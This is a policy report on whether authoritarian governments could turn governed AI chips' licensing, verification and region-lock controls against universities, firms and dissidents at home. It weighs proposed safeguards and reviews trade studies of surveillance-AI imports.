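# Would authoritarian states turn governed AI chips against people at home?

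## What a governed AI chip is and how a state could misuse one

A governed AI chip has built-in means to report on or restrict how its owner uses it. The chips are AI accelerators, the processors used to train and run AI models, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) in data centres. Over the past few years, researchers have proposed designs in which an accelerator checks a signed policy or licence before it runs a job. The proposals are meant to counter chip smuggling and dangerous AI projects, and to check compliance with treaties. They also raise the worry that a government with little respect for its citizens' rights would get hold of the same controls and use them against opponents at home. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, lists abuse by authoritarian governments among the political objections to the whole approach.

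Accelerators of this class belong mostly to a few very large companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. By then, the world total had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s (an Nvidia data-centre GPU commonly used as the unit of measurement), according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). AI laboratories tend to rent their chips or use those of a parent company, so the owner and the user are often different parties. A control inside the chip acts on a machine and affects a person only through whoever runs that machine.

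### Why governments want rules in the hardware

Computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Ansari gives the standard reasons: large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, sellers can deny chips to a buyer, and anyone can count the operations a chip performs.

The most immediate motive for governing chips is to stop smuggling. The United States restricts exports of advanced accelerators to China, and *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), warned that smugglers were already getting around the rules. The Chip Security Act, a bill now before the US Congress, is a response to this. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported chips carry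 some mechanism for detecting whether anyone has diverted them, and periodic inspections could count as one. The clause that Rehman quotes does not require a way to switch chips off. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the Chip Security Act among three chip-security bills that may go into the annual defence bill.

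Other proposals go further and would have chips stop any training run above a set size unless the model had passed safety tests. Rival states could also use chips to check whether they were keeping their promises to each other. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that chips which run only under licence would make each country more confident that the others were complying, and so give it more reason to cooperate.

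None of these motives involves domestic politics. This report is about repurposing, which means using a chip's control functions against domestic political targets, whatever those functions were originally for.

### Inside a flexHEG device

The most fully developed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a study for ARIA, a British government research agency. A flexHEG adds two parts to the accelerator.

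The first part is a sealed, tamper-proof enclosure around the accelerator and its memory. If someone tries to open it, sensors trigger a response that wipes the secret keys inside and can also permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The second is the guarantee processor, a simpler processor inside the same enclosure. It sits between the accelerator and the outside world and can read the data and instructions that pass in either direction. It can also sign statements about what it has read and block the accelerator from working. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it might require new firmware about every three months and shut the chip down if none arrives.

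The design uses digital signatures to control who decides what goes into that firmware. Each signature scheme has a secret key that produces signatures and a public key that anyone can use to check them but not to forge them. The manufacturer stores the public key in the chip. The matching secret key is the policy key, and its holder can issue rules or licences that the chip will accept. Several parties can each hold a policy key, and the chip can be set to require signatures from all of them or only some. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) make it a design goal that updates take effect only when enough of these pre-specified parties have signed. The parties could range from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states.

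Ansari describes a related design by James Petrie that does without the enclosure. Each of some 10,000 small security blocks on the chip generates a random number. The key holder signs a licence, the block checks the signature against a public key permanently wired into it, and a valid licence tops up a usage allowance. The allowance falls as the chip works, and when it reaches zero, the block halts the piece of logic it guards and the chip stops functioning. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so together they need 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari thinks this transistor budget looks tight, though, once defences against physical attack are added.

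### Verification, rulesets and discretionary enforcement

The same hardware can support three quite different kinds of control.

Verification means the chip produces signed proof of some fact about its use or location, without restricting anything. Suppose three devices help train one model. Their guarantee processors can add up the signed receipts for the operations each device contributed and issue a single statement that the total is below some limit, without disclosing any of the three figures. The user can decline to provide the statement and accept any consequences.

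A ruleset is a set of rules that the chip enforces automatically and in the same way for every user. For example, it could limit the size of training runs. Changing the ruleset requires a signed update.

Discretionary enforcement is the power to restrict a chosen user's chips case by case. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) separates it from rulesets because it lets an authority restrict particular devices more or less arbitrarily. Its main instrument is the operating licence, a signed and usually expiring permission without which a particular chip stops or slows down. In a RAND Corporation scheme summarised by Ansari, an unlicensed GPU drops to 1% of its performance. Licences expire because an owner controls what reaches the chip and could block a "stop" signal, but can't keep a licence from lapsing by blocking signals.

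*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes letting affected people vote on an AI agent's computing budget. It notes that when permission takes the form of a signed licence, making a decision also enforces it. The proposal's purpose is democratic, but the same is true for anyone who holds the key, so an official can decline to renew a licence without needing police to carry out the decision.

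A ruleset is probably harder to distinguish from discretionary enforcement than the definitions suggest. If an update can contain arbitrary code, it can contain a list of chip serial numbers, and a rule that applies only to those chips is effectively discretionary. Much therefore depends on who must sign updates, and the designers propose several safeguards for this.

### Surveillance on a chip, and control through a chip

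A repressive government might use accelerators in two ways that people often confuse. The first is to run surveillance software on them. Any modern accelerator, governed or not, can supply the computing power that facial recognition needs. CNAS names mass surveillance among the harms that AI systems make possible, and a government that wants this needs chips, cameras and software, but not a guarantee processor.

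The other way is to turn the chip's control functions against its users. For example, a ministry could let the licence on a university's cluster lapse, or order a cloud company to produce signed records of what a customer trained. This report is about this second kind of use, which requires hardware that ordinary accelerators lack.

The distinction matters because the extensive material on the first kind of use does not prove the second. It also affects what one should fear. A guarantee processor is poor at recognising dissent. Petrie and colleagues admit that a chip cannot detect whether a user searching for software flaws means to repair or exploit them, because that depends on what the user does with the answer. A political purpose would be at least as hard to detect. An official who wanted to punish a particular critic would therefore have to learn from another source which chips the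 critic depended on. That source may well be a registry of chips and their owners, which Aarne and Petrie expect a working system would need so that inspectors could look for tampering. Ansari relays a warning from earlier work that oppressive policymakers could misuse such registries.

### Three routes to control

A state could come to hold this power in at least three ways.

**Delegated licensing.** By default, the manufacturer or the exporting government would hold the policy keys to governed chips, and an importing country would gain control only if the key holder shared it. Aarne and Petrie discuss an arrangement that does this, in which each device would need its own licence from the government of the place where it is meant to operate. They say this would give that government substantially more power over individual users, and that it could abuse that power. Ansari expects importing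 states to resist chips that a foreign power can disable, so an exporter might plausibly offer them a share in the licensing as a concession. If the exporter signs each licence at the importer's request, it can decline to go along when the importer denies someone a licence for obviously political reasons. It has no such chance if the chip accepts the importer's signature directly and requires it.

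**Compelled reporting.** A state could, without needing a key, order local data centres to hand over the signed records their chips produce. Petrie and colleagues note that a user's choice to share verified claims could be entirely free or compelled by a government. The records could include digital fingerprints of training data, so an authority with its own copy of a banned archive could in principle check whether a laboratory had trained a model on it. Petrie and colleagues argue that verification alone gives a state no coercive power it did not already have. That seems right about coercion, but a signed record is harder to falsify than a company's own logs, which makes it more useful to whoever can demand it.

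**Domestic production.** Aarne and Petrie expect the public keys to be put into the guarantee processor during assembly. A state that controls assembly can therefore choose the keys and keep the matching private keys, without answering to anyone abroad. This is the most complete form of control, but few states could attempt it because TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominate advanced chipmaking. China is the main candidate. Ansari cites one assessment that Chinese chipmaking is generations behind in key segments, and another that recent Chinese chips are approaching parity with Western designs.

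### Who the targets might be

Three groups come up in discussions of domestic abuse, and chip controls would reach them unequally.

Dissidents seldom own data-centre accelerators. Someone who wants an AI model free of official censorship can download an open-weight model, whose files anyone may copy and run, and use it on a gaming computer. Aarne and Petrie think regulators could probably exempt consumer GPUs. If they did, governed chips would let a state reach dissidents only through hosting companies, which it can already pressure in other ways.

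Universities are more exposed because many run their own clusters, so a licence requirement would apply to them directly. Ansari mentions suppression of academic and open-source research as a risk of centralised control over computing.

Private firms own or rent most of the hardware, so they have the most to lose. An AI company whose product runs on accelerators would have to stop operating if its licence lapsed. A government might use this power to pressure an owner who has fallen out with the leadership, or to favour a competitor. It would rarely need to refuse a renewal, because firms that must renew every few months would know that it could.

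### What can count as evidence when there are no cases

No government is known to have used a chip's updatable rules in this way, but that is weak reassurance because governments have had almost no opportunity to do so. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) repeats the finding that enforcement mechanisms remain largely policy proposals, and Ansari classes both flexHEG and hardware off-switches as needing further research. Location checks, a simple form of verification, are closer to use. Ansari rates the software-based kind as near-term, meaning it still needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Petrie and Aarne estimate that, once manufacturers start work, chips with built-in flexHEG parts would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the rest in frontier AI development. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would keep running for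 years with few or no guarantees.

So the evidence has to be indirect. The design documents are the strongest evidence, because readers can work out from them what a key holder could do. But readers can't learn from them whether a given government would do it, and manufacturers may build something different.

Statistics on trade in surveillance technology cover many countries over many years, so researchers can use them to check whether autocracies buy more of it and whether repression rises afterwards. They are weaker evidence about governed AI chips, because buyers of facial recognition wanted surveillance, while buyers of these chips would want computing and receive the controls along with it.

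Case records give more direct evidence of repurposing, which here includes a government buying network equipment for one purpose and then using it on its opponents. But such cases come to light through journalists, researchers and courts, and nobody counts the governments that bought similar equipment and did not repurpose it. The records can therefore establish that repurposing happens, but they give very little basis for estimating how often.

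Past orders to put controls inside computers and phones can help show whether a state can get manufacturers to comply and what makes it back down. But accelerators have few owners who may object, compared with millions for phones.

China's existing controls over AI models, cloud services and chip purchases are the most closely related evidence, and the hardest to interpret. They can show that a state is willing to govern AI for political ends. But they may equally mean that the state has little need for a policy key, if it can already get what it wants from the companies that own the chips.

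## What the proposed designs would let a government do

The design papers give enough detail to work out what a government holding the keys could do to a particular user. Aarne and Petrie accept that a worldwide regime for controlling computing would have "significant potential for abuse", and they propose a series of safeguards. But their main worry is that one state would misuse its power over other states. Several of the safeguards give much less protection to people whose own government holds the keys.

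### What a government needs to single out one user

Operating licences supply the four things a government needs to stop one owner's chips without stopping anyone else's: an identity for each chip, a record of who owns it, a signing key, and an expiry date on whatever the key signs.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a licence as a signed message that states how much computing it allows and can also include a licence number and the chip's permanent device ID. The device ID is meant to prevent fraud, since without it an owner could copy one licence onto a thousand chips. But it also lets the issuer decide chip by chip who gets a licence, and removing it would make the licence nearly useless. The same paper proposes a registry of the chips' public keys that regulators could match with an ownership record.

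Aarne and Petrie think a flexHEG system could do without a registry only if the enclosures were perfectly tamper-proof, the chips could block every violation on their own, and nobody was worried about ungoverned chips. They think it very unlikely that all three conditions would hold when states first come to rely on the technology.

A registry doesn't list the tenants who rent accelerators, and if a tenant's accelerators lose their licences, the host can move the work to other chips. To target a tenant, a government needs the host's customer records and cooperation.

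A chip checks very little before it accepts a signed firmware update or licence, and the check doesn't depend on why anyone signed or declined to. In Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode for a firmware update, the guarantee processor computes a digital fingerprint of the new firmware, counts the valid signatures from different approved signers, and accepts the firmware as soon as the count reaches the required number. A licence needs much the same check, with the device ID added.

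How soon a refusal takes effect depends on how the chip measures time. With a secure real-time clock, the licence ends on a known date, but if the chip counts processor cycles instead, an owner can make the licence last longer by leaving the chip idle. Either way, the government can't destroy the chip remotely, because Petrie and colleagues keep the self-disabling circuit separate from the guarantee processor to prevent this. A chip without a licence stays intact and works again when it receives a new one, which if anything makes refusal more useful as a form of pressure.

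Verification and rulesets are clumsier tools for this purpose. Verification produces signed records, but a government would have to punish what they reveal by other means. A ruleset can list particular chips, or it can use general wording that in practice fits only one user. Aarne and Petrie describe an international version of the second approach, in which a coalition with enough votes writes a rule that throttles a type of chip or AI model used mainly in one rival state. A domestic version might restrict an unusual training technique that a disfavoured company relies on. Such a rule would need no registry, but it would also affect anyone else who used the technique, and every chip owner who installed the update would have a copy of the rule.

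| What the government needs | Verification | Ruleset | Operating licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip's identity | Yes, to know which chip signed the record | Only if the rule lists chips | Yes, to choose which chips to renew |
| Link from chip to owner | Yes | Only if the rule lists chips | Yes |
| Policy key | No, since the chip signs | Yes, often with other signers | Yes, unless the key holder cooperates |
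| Expiry date | No | Yes, or owners can keep the old rules | Yes |
| Direct effect on the target | Disclosure | Blocked workloads | Stopped or slowed chips |

### A university with 256 chips

A hypothetical university owns 256 accelerators, in 32 servers of eight. Each chip needs a new licence from a national ministry every 30 days, measured by a real-time clock, and the eight chips in a server share an expiry date. The university has spread these dates over the month so that one failed licence delivery can't stop all the servers. One server is due for renewal each day, except on days 15 and 30, when two are.

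On day 0, the ministry looks up the university in the registry and puts its 256 device IDs on a do-not-renew list. The first eight chips stop on day 1. By day 10, 80 have stopped, by day 15 half have, and on day 30 the last 16 stop. Over the month, the cluster delivers 3,824 chip-days of computing instead of the usual 7,680.

A training run that uses all 256 chips at once stops as early as day 1. The researchers have to restart it on 248 chips, then on 240 the next day, and so on. With the RAND scheme's 1% fallback, the whole cluster would end up with the power of about two and a half working chips.

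No other university notices anything, and the ministry can change its mind at any point. Refusing eight renewals and then granting them again would be a fairly clear warning. The staggered dates also help the university a little, because it finds out about the ban when it has lost only 3% of its chips and then has a few weeks to go to court or find computing elsewhere.

The university may have trouble proving that the ministry withheld the licences, though. Petrie and colleagues point out that a licence is generally enough to prove that someone issued it, but that proving nobody has issued one is technically harder. The ministry could insist that it had sent the licences and that the university's equipment was faulty, at least until someone asked it to send them again.

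Now suppose that the chips accept a licence from any one of five states, including the home state. Aarne and Petrie suggest an arrangement like this because all the issuers would have to agree before anyone's devices could be disabled. If each of the four foreign governments went along with a politically motivated refusal half the time, independently of the others, the ministry would succeed in one attempt out of 16 on average. The figure of a half is invented, like the university, and assuming independence favours the design, because five allied governments with similar ideas about "extremism" would behave more like a single issuer.

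This protection depends on how many signatures the chip needs. Petrie and colleagues also mention licences that all, or a majority, of a group of governments must sign, which they say would ensure international accountability. If all five issuers had to sign, the home ministry could stop the university's chips by refusing, so the university would be worse off than with five independent issuers and no better off than with one.

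| Signatures required, out of five | States that must agree to impose an abusive rule | Refusals that stop one user's chips |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 5 |
| Three | 3 | 3 |
| All five | 5 | 1 |

If a chip needs *k* signatures out of *n*, then *n* − *k* + 1 refusals are enough to block approval. (Aarne and Petrie give the number needed for a veto as *n* − *k*, which is one too few.) Requiring many signatures therefore protects users from new rules but makes it easier to refuse them licences. To protect users, a scheme with both would need a high threshold for new rules and a low one for licences, so "multilateral control" is not by itself a safeguard.

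The arrangement that is best for the university would also let a smuggler or a secret weapons programme keep its chips running with the help of only one friendly government. Governments that want to use licences to enforce export controls would probably object. Ansari notes that there are conceptual proposals to spread the power to disable chips across several jurisdictions, but that nobody has designed one in detail.

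### Safeguards against a government that controls its courts, customs and data centres

Suppose next that the government imports its chips but controls everything that happens to them after they arrive.

**Licences from abroad.** The any-of-five licence offers moderate protection. Petrie and Aarne note that licences can travel by any channel and don't require an internet connection, so a foreign one could reach the campus on a memory stick, and the chip would accept it whatever a local court had ruled. The government could criminalise loading a foreign licence, or have customs admit only chips that recognise its own key. Both measures would be public and need officials to enforce them. The safeguard therefore rules out the quiet method in the example, but it can't protect a university from a government willing to confiscate the servers.

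**Consent of several states to rule changes** is harder to get round, because a domestic court can't order a foreign government to sign. In Aarne and Petrie's preferred configuration, the approvers are major states or blocs, and all of them must sign a new ruleset. Each ruleset expires after, say, three months, but a smaller group can extend the existing one if the approvers disagree. They expect a larger and more diverse group of approvers to protect better against abuse, though it would act more slowly and tend to adopt only rules that its most risk-tolerant member could accept.

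The approval process has weak points. Petrie and Aarne suggest that changes to a file of settings, within a permitted range, might need fewer signatures than a full update, which could matter a great deal if the settings included a list of exempt or restricted chips. An update can also change who has to approve later updates, so a single agreement among the approvers could give one government permanent control. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), an earlier version of the proposal, lists the implications of this as a question for further research, along with what happens if someone steals or deletes a signing key. Foreign approvers may also not care about a rule that hurts another country's dissidents, or may want something in return for their signature.

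A stricter option would be a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. Aarne and Petrie say a system could achieve this in practice by never forcing anyone to install an update. This would prevent anyone from adding a licence requirement to chips sold without one. However, owners could also refuse security patches, and the original rules would have to be strict enough to cover dangers that were still unknown.

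Aarne and Petrie propose a guaranteed baseline of computation, which they compare to a bill of rights. A chip that has lost its licence, or whose ruleset has expired, would fall back to a restricted mode that no approver can revoke. In that mode, it could still run anything if it confirmed that it was in a small enough cluster with a slow enough connection to the outside. They would set the limit at roughly the amount of computing that malicious actors could get anyway. The chip could also run workloads that some authority had once approved as safe, such as answering queries with a specific AI model.

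If the limit were eight chips, the university in the example would keep all 32 of its servers, but only as separate machines. It could still run existing models and train small ones. It could no longer train one large model across the cluster, which is a much milder punishment than a shutdown. The baseline would bind the approvers even if they were united, and it doesn't depend on local judges. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* describes the exemption for small clusters as a possible safeguard against overreach.

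A baseline that nobody can revoke may be the hardest safeguard to build. Making it irrevocable also makes it hard to repair reliably, so a security flaw in it would remain unless the owners agreed to fix it. Petrie and Aarne add that the level is difficult to choose, because a generous baseline would defeat the purpose of governing the chips and a very low one would hardly differ from having none. Aarne and Petrie expect that early flexHEG devices might have to go without a baseline. In a state that censors, whoever signs the list of approved workloads chooses which models stay available, although a signature would be permanent once given.

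All the main proposals would put controls chiefly on data-centre accelerators. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* cites an estimate that these made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. This restriction keeps phones and laptops out of reach, and a customs service can't add a guarantee processor to a gaming GPU that came without one. But it doesn't protect universities or AI companies, which use the chips that are covered. The controls could also be extended to other chips. CNAS thinks limited mechanisms on consumer GPUs may be useful if those GPUs come under export controls, and the engineering paper says regulators may have to cover more hardware if it becomes possible to train dangerous models on cheaper chips.

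Aarne and Petrie stress that a flexHEG user would always know what they were verifying and could always decline, for instance if the demand was illegal. But a government that controls the courts also controls what counts as illegal, so the right to decline would give users little protection. CNAS suggests using operating licences against users who refuse a verification that the law requires. If a scheme combined flexHEG with such licences, a university that refused a required verification would lose the use of its chips.

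The first half of the promise is more durable. The hardware is meant to prevent secret monitoring, so an owner would at least learn what the authorities had asked about, and could tell others or stop that work.

A government without a policy key could still get rules enforced on chips by requiring the owners to commit to them. Petrie and colleagues describe a "binding commitment", which lets owners lock their own devices to a set of rules for a fixed period and prove to others that they have done so. Even the owner can't undo it before the period ends. Petrie and colleagues present this as a voluntary option between verification and imposed rules, but a ministry could make it a condition of a university's funding or a company's business permit, without having to sign anything itself.

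**Region locks.** A region-locked chip stops working unless it can show that it is close enough to an approved landmark server, by timing a signal's trip there and back. Aarne and Petrie consider this control less open to abuse, because the owner of the servers can decide where chips work but can't discriminate among devices. Petrie and colleagues are more guarded, because if a chip's signal identifies it, the landmark can shut it down by not answering. Anonymous signals would prevent that, but the authority could refuse to answer them. Chips could also trust landmarks run by several states, though in the middle of a large country the only landmarks close enough would probably belong to the home government.

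A government that runs the network could more simply slow down all traffic from one campus, which would make the chips there appear to be too far away. Anonymous signals would not prevent this, because the delay applies to the whole connection. The government could also draw the permitted area to exclude the campus. These location measurements are normally accurate only to the level of a country, but Petrie and colleagues say they can be very precise when the landmark is nearby. A university that runs its own data centre can be identified by its address, so a government could still single it out using a control that treats all devices alike.

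Aarne and Petrie also suggest that states could write protections against abuse into their laws or constitutions. These protections may well help in a country with independent judges, but elsewhere they depend on the goodwill of the government they are supposed to restrain.

### A government that makes its own chips

Each of these safeguards depends on what the manufacturer puts in the chip, so none would constrain a government that designs and builds its own. Such a government could choose the keys and leave out the baseline. The flexHEG designers want everything to be open source so that rival governments can trust it, but that would also let any government able to manufacture the chips copy the hardware and change who controls it.

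International inspection would catch some attempts to do this secretly. Aarne and Petrie would place inspectors in the factories and test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. They calculate that testing at that rate would have a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 doctored chips. The same formula gives only 23% for a batch of 256, which would be enough for the university in the example. Aarne and Petrie would also assign chips to customers at random, so that nobody could steer a small doctored batch to a chosen buyer. A government targeting one university would then have to tamper with a large share of production, and the inspectors would almost certainly notice.

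But all this assumes that the government still wants to appear to follow the agreement. Aarne and Petrie accept that no technical mechanism could stop a country with independent chip production from leaving the agreement and making chips without flexHEG protections. They suggest that the supply chain could be deliberately spread out so that no single state or bloc can make such chips alone, and they note that no state currently has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced ones.

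That is more reassuring about frontier AI than about domestic repression, because a government can put a licence requirement in a chip that isn't among the world's best. But it would have to make universities and firms use its chips when better foreign ones were available, so it would need import restrictions or procurement rules as well as a factory.

### Misuse by the operator of the scheme

Most of the engineering work focuses on how people might circumvent the controls, rather than how a government might misuse them. CNAS follows computer security convention in using "adversary" for anyone who tries to circumvent the mechanism, such as a company evading regulations. By that definition, the university trying to keep its cluster running is the adversary, not the ministry. Ansari sorts attackers into commercial firms, well-resourced non-state groups and nation states, and considers how each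 might defeat the controls.

Work of this kind strengthens the operator's position. Ansari expects commercial firms mainly to attack weaknesses in firmware or licence-checking, which existing techniques can in principle counter. Ansari expects only nation states to be able to edit circuits or fully reverse-engineer a chip. A university is unlikely to do better than a commercial firm, so it would have practically no way to escape its own government's control if its chips could withstand a hostile intelligence service.

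*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* addresses misuse by the operator more directly, warning that a government body monitoring AI chips might come to control which AI activities people can carry out. The body could also extend its surveillance and control of the public beyond what preventing harm requires. Even an honest agency would attract attackers, who might turn its enforcement powers on legitimate users. The paper recommends requiring several countries to agree to updates, having chips disclose information only with the owner's knowledge and consent, and providing judicial review and whistleblower protection. It also says that authoritarian governments already have facial recognition and internet censorship, and that it is unclear how much chip controls would add to these powers.

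That assessment seems fair for surveillance. It is less convincing for licences, because neither facial recognition nor internet censorship stops a computer in a university's own building from running.

Aarne and Petrie offer a different defence, arguing that governments are unlikely to adopt anything like flexHEGs unless they come to see AI as about as dangerous as nuclear technology, in which case they would impose some form of oversight anyway. FlexHEGs could make that oversight more private, transparent and multilateral. This is a decent argument for flexHEGs over cruder controls if the government's real concern is dangerous AI, but a government mainly concerned with its critics would have no reason to choose the private and multilateral version.

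A basic licence could be one of the first parts that engineers build. Petrie and Aarne think new firmware might be enough to make existing accelerators require occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator, if the companies that sign the chips' firmware help. CNAS suggests such firmware updates as a short-term measure for chips exported to places with a high risk of smuggling. Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock some functions of a processor, is a commercial precedent. Ansari reports that RAND considers its own licensing scheme similar.

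The safeguards are further from being ready. Ansari rates shared cryptographic control over training runs as speculative, with no prototype and no settled answer to what should happen when a signatory fails to respond. The irrevocable baseline may have to wait for later generations of flexHEG. Early licensed chips would therefore probably have one license issuer and no guaranteed minimum of computing. If an importing government persuaded the exporter to delegate licensing at that stage, it would have the same power as the ministry in the example, where nobody else could renew the university's chips.

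## Statistical studies of who imports surveillance AI and what follows

Researchers have counted the countries that import facial recognition and telecommunications equipment and measured what happened to protest and censorship afterwards. Their results suggest which governments would want a policy key, and what governments do with general-purpose equipment with built-in controls.

### Counting the deals

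*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) has the largest dataset, which covers trade in facial recognition from 2008 to 2021. Beraja and colleagues started with *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, an index that Steven Feldstein compiled for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in 2019. Feldstein had one full-time researcher and some volunteers, and offered the index only as a snapshot. Its bibliography has 1,300 entries on 75 importing countries, and Beraja and colleagues confirmed that 313 of those entries described actual trade deals.

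They then searched the websites and press coverage of every company in the index and of the surveillance AI companies in a financial database. Software picked out possible deals, and a person checked each one. They found 1,636 deals, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. China had the most export deals, with 250, and the United States had 215.

The data include only deals that someone announced. American companies might be reluctant to announce sales to autocracies, so Beraja and colleagues repeated their comparisons of China with the rest of the world without the United States, and got very similar results. That check doesn't account for Chinese sales that neither side made public. If repressive governments hide their purchases more often than others do, the data understate how much they buy. But some governments advertise their cameras to discourage protesters, which would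 have the opposite effect.

The data also include sales to private companies, since such companies often work as government subcontractors. Beraja and colleagues know the price of only about 5% of the deals, so in most of their analysis a camera system for one bridge counts the same as a network for a whole city.

### China's exports and their buyers

To find out whether surveillance AI is unusual, Beraja and colleagues compare it with 16 categories of goods from UN trade statistics, which they chose to match frontier fields such as robotics, drones and genomics. For each exporter, importer and technology, they record a 1 if there was any trade and a 0 if there was none. They then estimate this equation:

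trade = β₀ + β₁ × China + β₂ × AI + β₃ × (China × AI) + controls + error

"China" is 1 when the exporter is China, and "AI" is 1 when the product is surveillance AI. The controls include both countries' GDP and the distance between them. β₁ measures how China differs from other exporters in ordinary frontier goods, and β₂ measures how surveillance AI differs from those goods when the exporter is not China. β₃ is the extra likelihood of a trade link when China exports surveillance AI, beyond what the other two terms predict.

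The estimate of β₃ is 0.474. In other words, the gap between surveillance AI and other frontier goods is 47 percentage points more favourable to AI when the exporter is China. (Beraja and colleagues describe this as a comparison with China's other exports alone, but the calculation also subtracts the same gap for the rest of the world.)

Similar equations use the importer's type of government in place of "China". Autocracies and weak democracies are countries that score below 7 on the Polity scale of political institutions, which runs from −10 to 10. The table gives the main estimates with their standard errors. An estimate less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

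| What the estimate measures | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| China's extra likelihood of exporting surveillance AI | 0.474 | 0.030 |
| Extra likelihood that autocracies and weak democracies import it, from any country | 0.033 | 0.007 |
| China's tilt toward autocracies and weak democracies | 0.222 | 0.103 |
| The United States' tilt toward them | −0.015 | 0.077 |

After adjusting for GDP and distance, autocracies and weak democracies were about as likely as mature democracies to have a surveillance AI deal, but less likely to import other frontier goods. The same regression gives −0.038 for their imports of those other goods, which nearly cancels out the figure of 0.033. Surveillance AI therefore makes up more of their frontier technology imports, but mature democracies had more deals, averaging 18.2 each before adjustment, compared with 8.5 for the rest.

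China's own tilt toward autocracies and weak democracies is much larger. These countries were 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from China, relative to its other frontier exports. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 42 points. American exports show no tilt. Beraja and colleagues also compare the two exporters directly and find a difference of 0.324 (standard error 0.103), which is unlikely to be due to chance.

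It is harder to tell why China's customers differ. Chinese aid doesn't account for it. Three of the 23 American companies in the data have policies against some sales of this kind, but American exports already leaned toward mature democracies before the first of those policies was adopted in 2018. China's tilt in that earlier period was 0.166 (standard error 0.099), which is less conclusive than the full-period result. The appendix gives identical Chinese estimates for a check that uses only deals from Feldstein's index, so one set may be a mistake, and the two shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

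Other features of the buyers matter about as much as their politics. Beraja and colleagues ran the same test on 167 economic, political and social characteristics, and countries with above-median populations had a tilt of 0.215, almost the same as autocracies and weak democracies. The 167 don't include crime rates, a notable gap because *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (Greitens, 2020) found that countries with high crime rates were more likely to adopt Chinese surveillance technology, as were countries of strategic importance to China. Pressure from Beijing seems a less likely explanation, since *Export of Digital Surveillance Technologies From China to Developing Countries* (Hicks, 2022) reviewed the literature and found no reports of it.

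### Is a governed chip more like a camera system or an ordinary chip?

Beraja and colleagues examine China's frontier exports one category at a time and find that surveillance AI is the only one China sells disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies. The other categories include semiconductor devices such as integrated circuits (code 776 in the Standard International Trade Classification). If governed accelerators sold like other chips, we would not expect their sales to be particularly concentrated in repressive countries.

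This comparison is weaker than it looks. China apparently sells something in each of these categories to almost every country, so a yes-or-no measure of trade can hardly show a difference between the two groups of countries. The amount of trade is a better test, and it also shows only a small difference (0.028 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.025). But that figure covers all the ordinary frontier goods together, and even code 776 combines integrated circuits with diodes and transistors. Customs authorities usually classify accelerators sold as cards or complete servers under computer headings, which aren't among the 16. The trade figures also stop in 2020, two years before Nvidia released the H100.

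The nature of the product is probably a better guide to who would import governed chips than the trade codes are. Buyers would want the chips for computing rather than for the controls, so imports would mainly follow investment in data centres. A list of importing countries would therefore be very weak evidence of which governments meant to misuse the chips.

Hardly anyone except a government has a use for the power to sign licences, so an importing government's request for delegated licensing is closer to an order for a facial recognition system. If the pattern in surveillance AI carries over, autocracies and weak democracies would be somewhat keener to ask. It may well not carry over, since a government might also want a share in licensing simply to prevent a foreign power from switching off its data centres.

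### Imports in years of unrest

The timing of purchases is a better clue to motive than the type of buyer. Beraja and colleagues test whether a country is more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years when it has more unrest than usual. They adjust for permanent differences between countries and for changes that affect all countries in a given year. They measure unrest with GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports around the world.

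In autocracies and weak democracies, a one-standard-deviation increase in unrest is associated with a 7.3-percentage-point increase in the likelihood of importing surveillance AI from China that year. The standard error is 4.1 points, so the result is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. When the model allows each country its own trend over time, the estimate is 9.4 points with a standard error of 4.7, which is roughly significant at that level. Imports don't rise before unrest, and mature democracies show no similar pattern. Imports of Chinese weapons also rise in years of unrest, but Chinese investment in construction doesn't.

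This fits the idea that governments buy the technology to control protest, but the data contain no direct evidence of intent. A government might buy cameras after a riot mainly to catch looters. GDELT's categories of unrest are also broad, and include investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence. Because the data on both unrest and deals come largely from published reports, a year of heavy news coverage could raise both counts, although one would then expect the same pattern in mature democracies.

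American exports don't clearly rise with unrest, and Beraja and colleagues conclude that the demand is specifically for Chinese technology. But the American estimate is positive and very imprecise (0.110, with a standard error of 0.152), so the effect could still be substantial.

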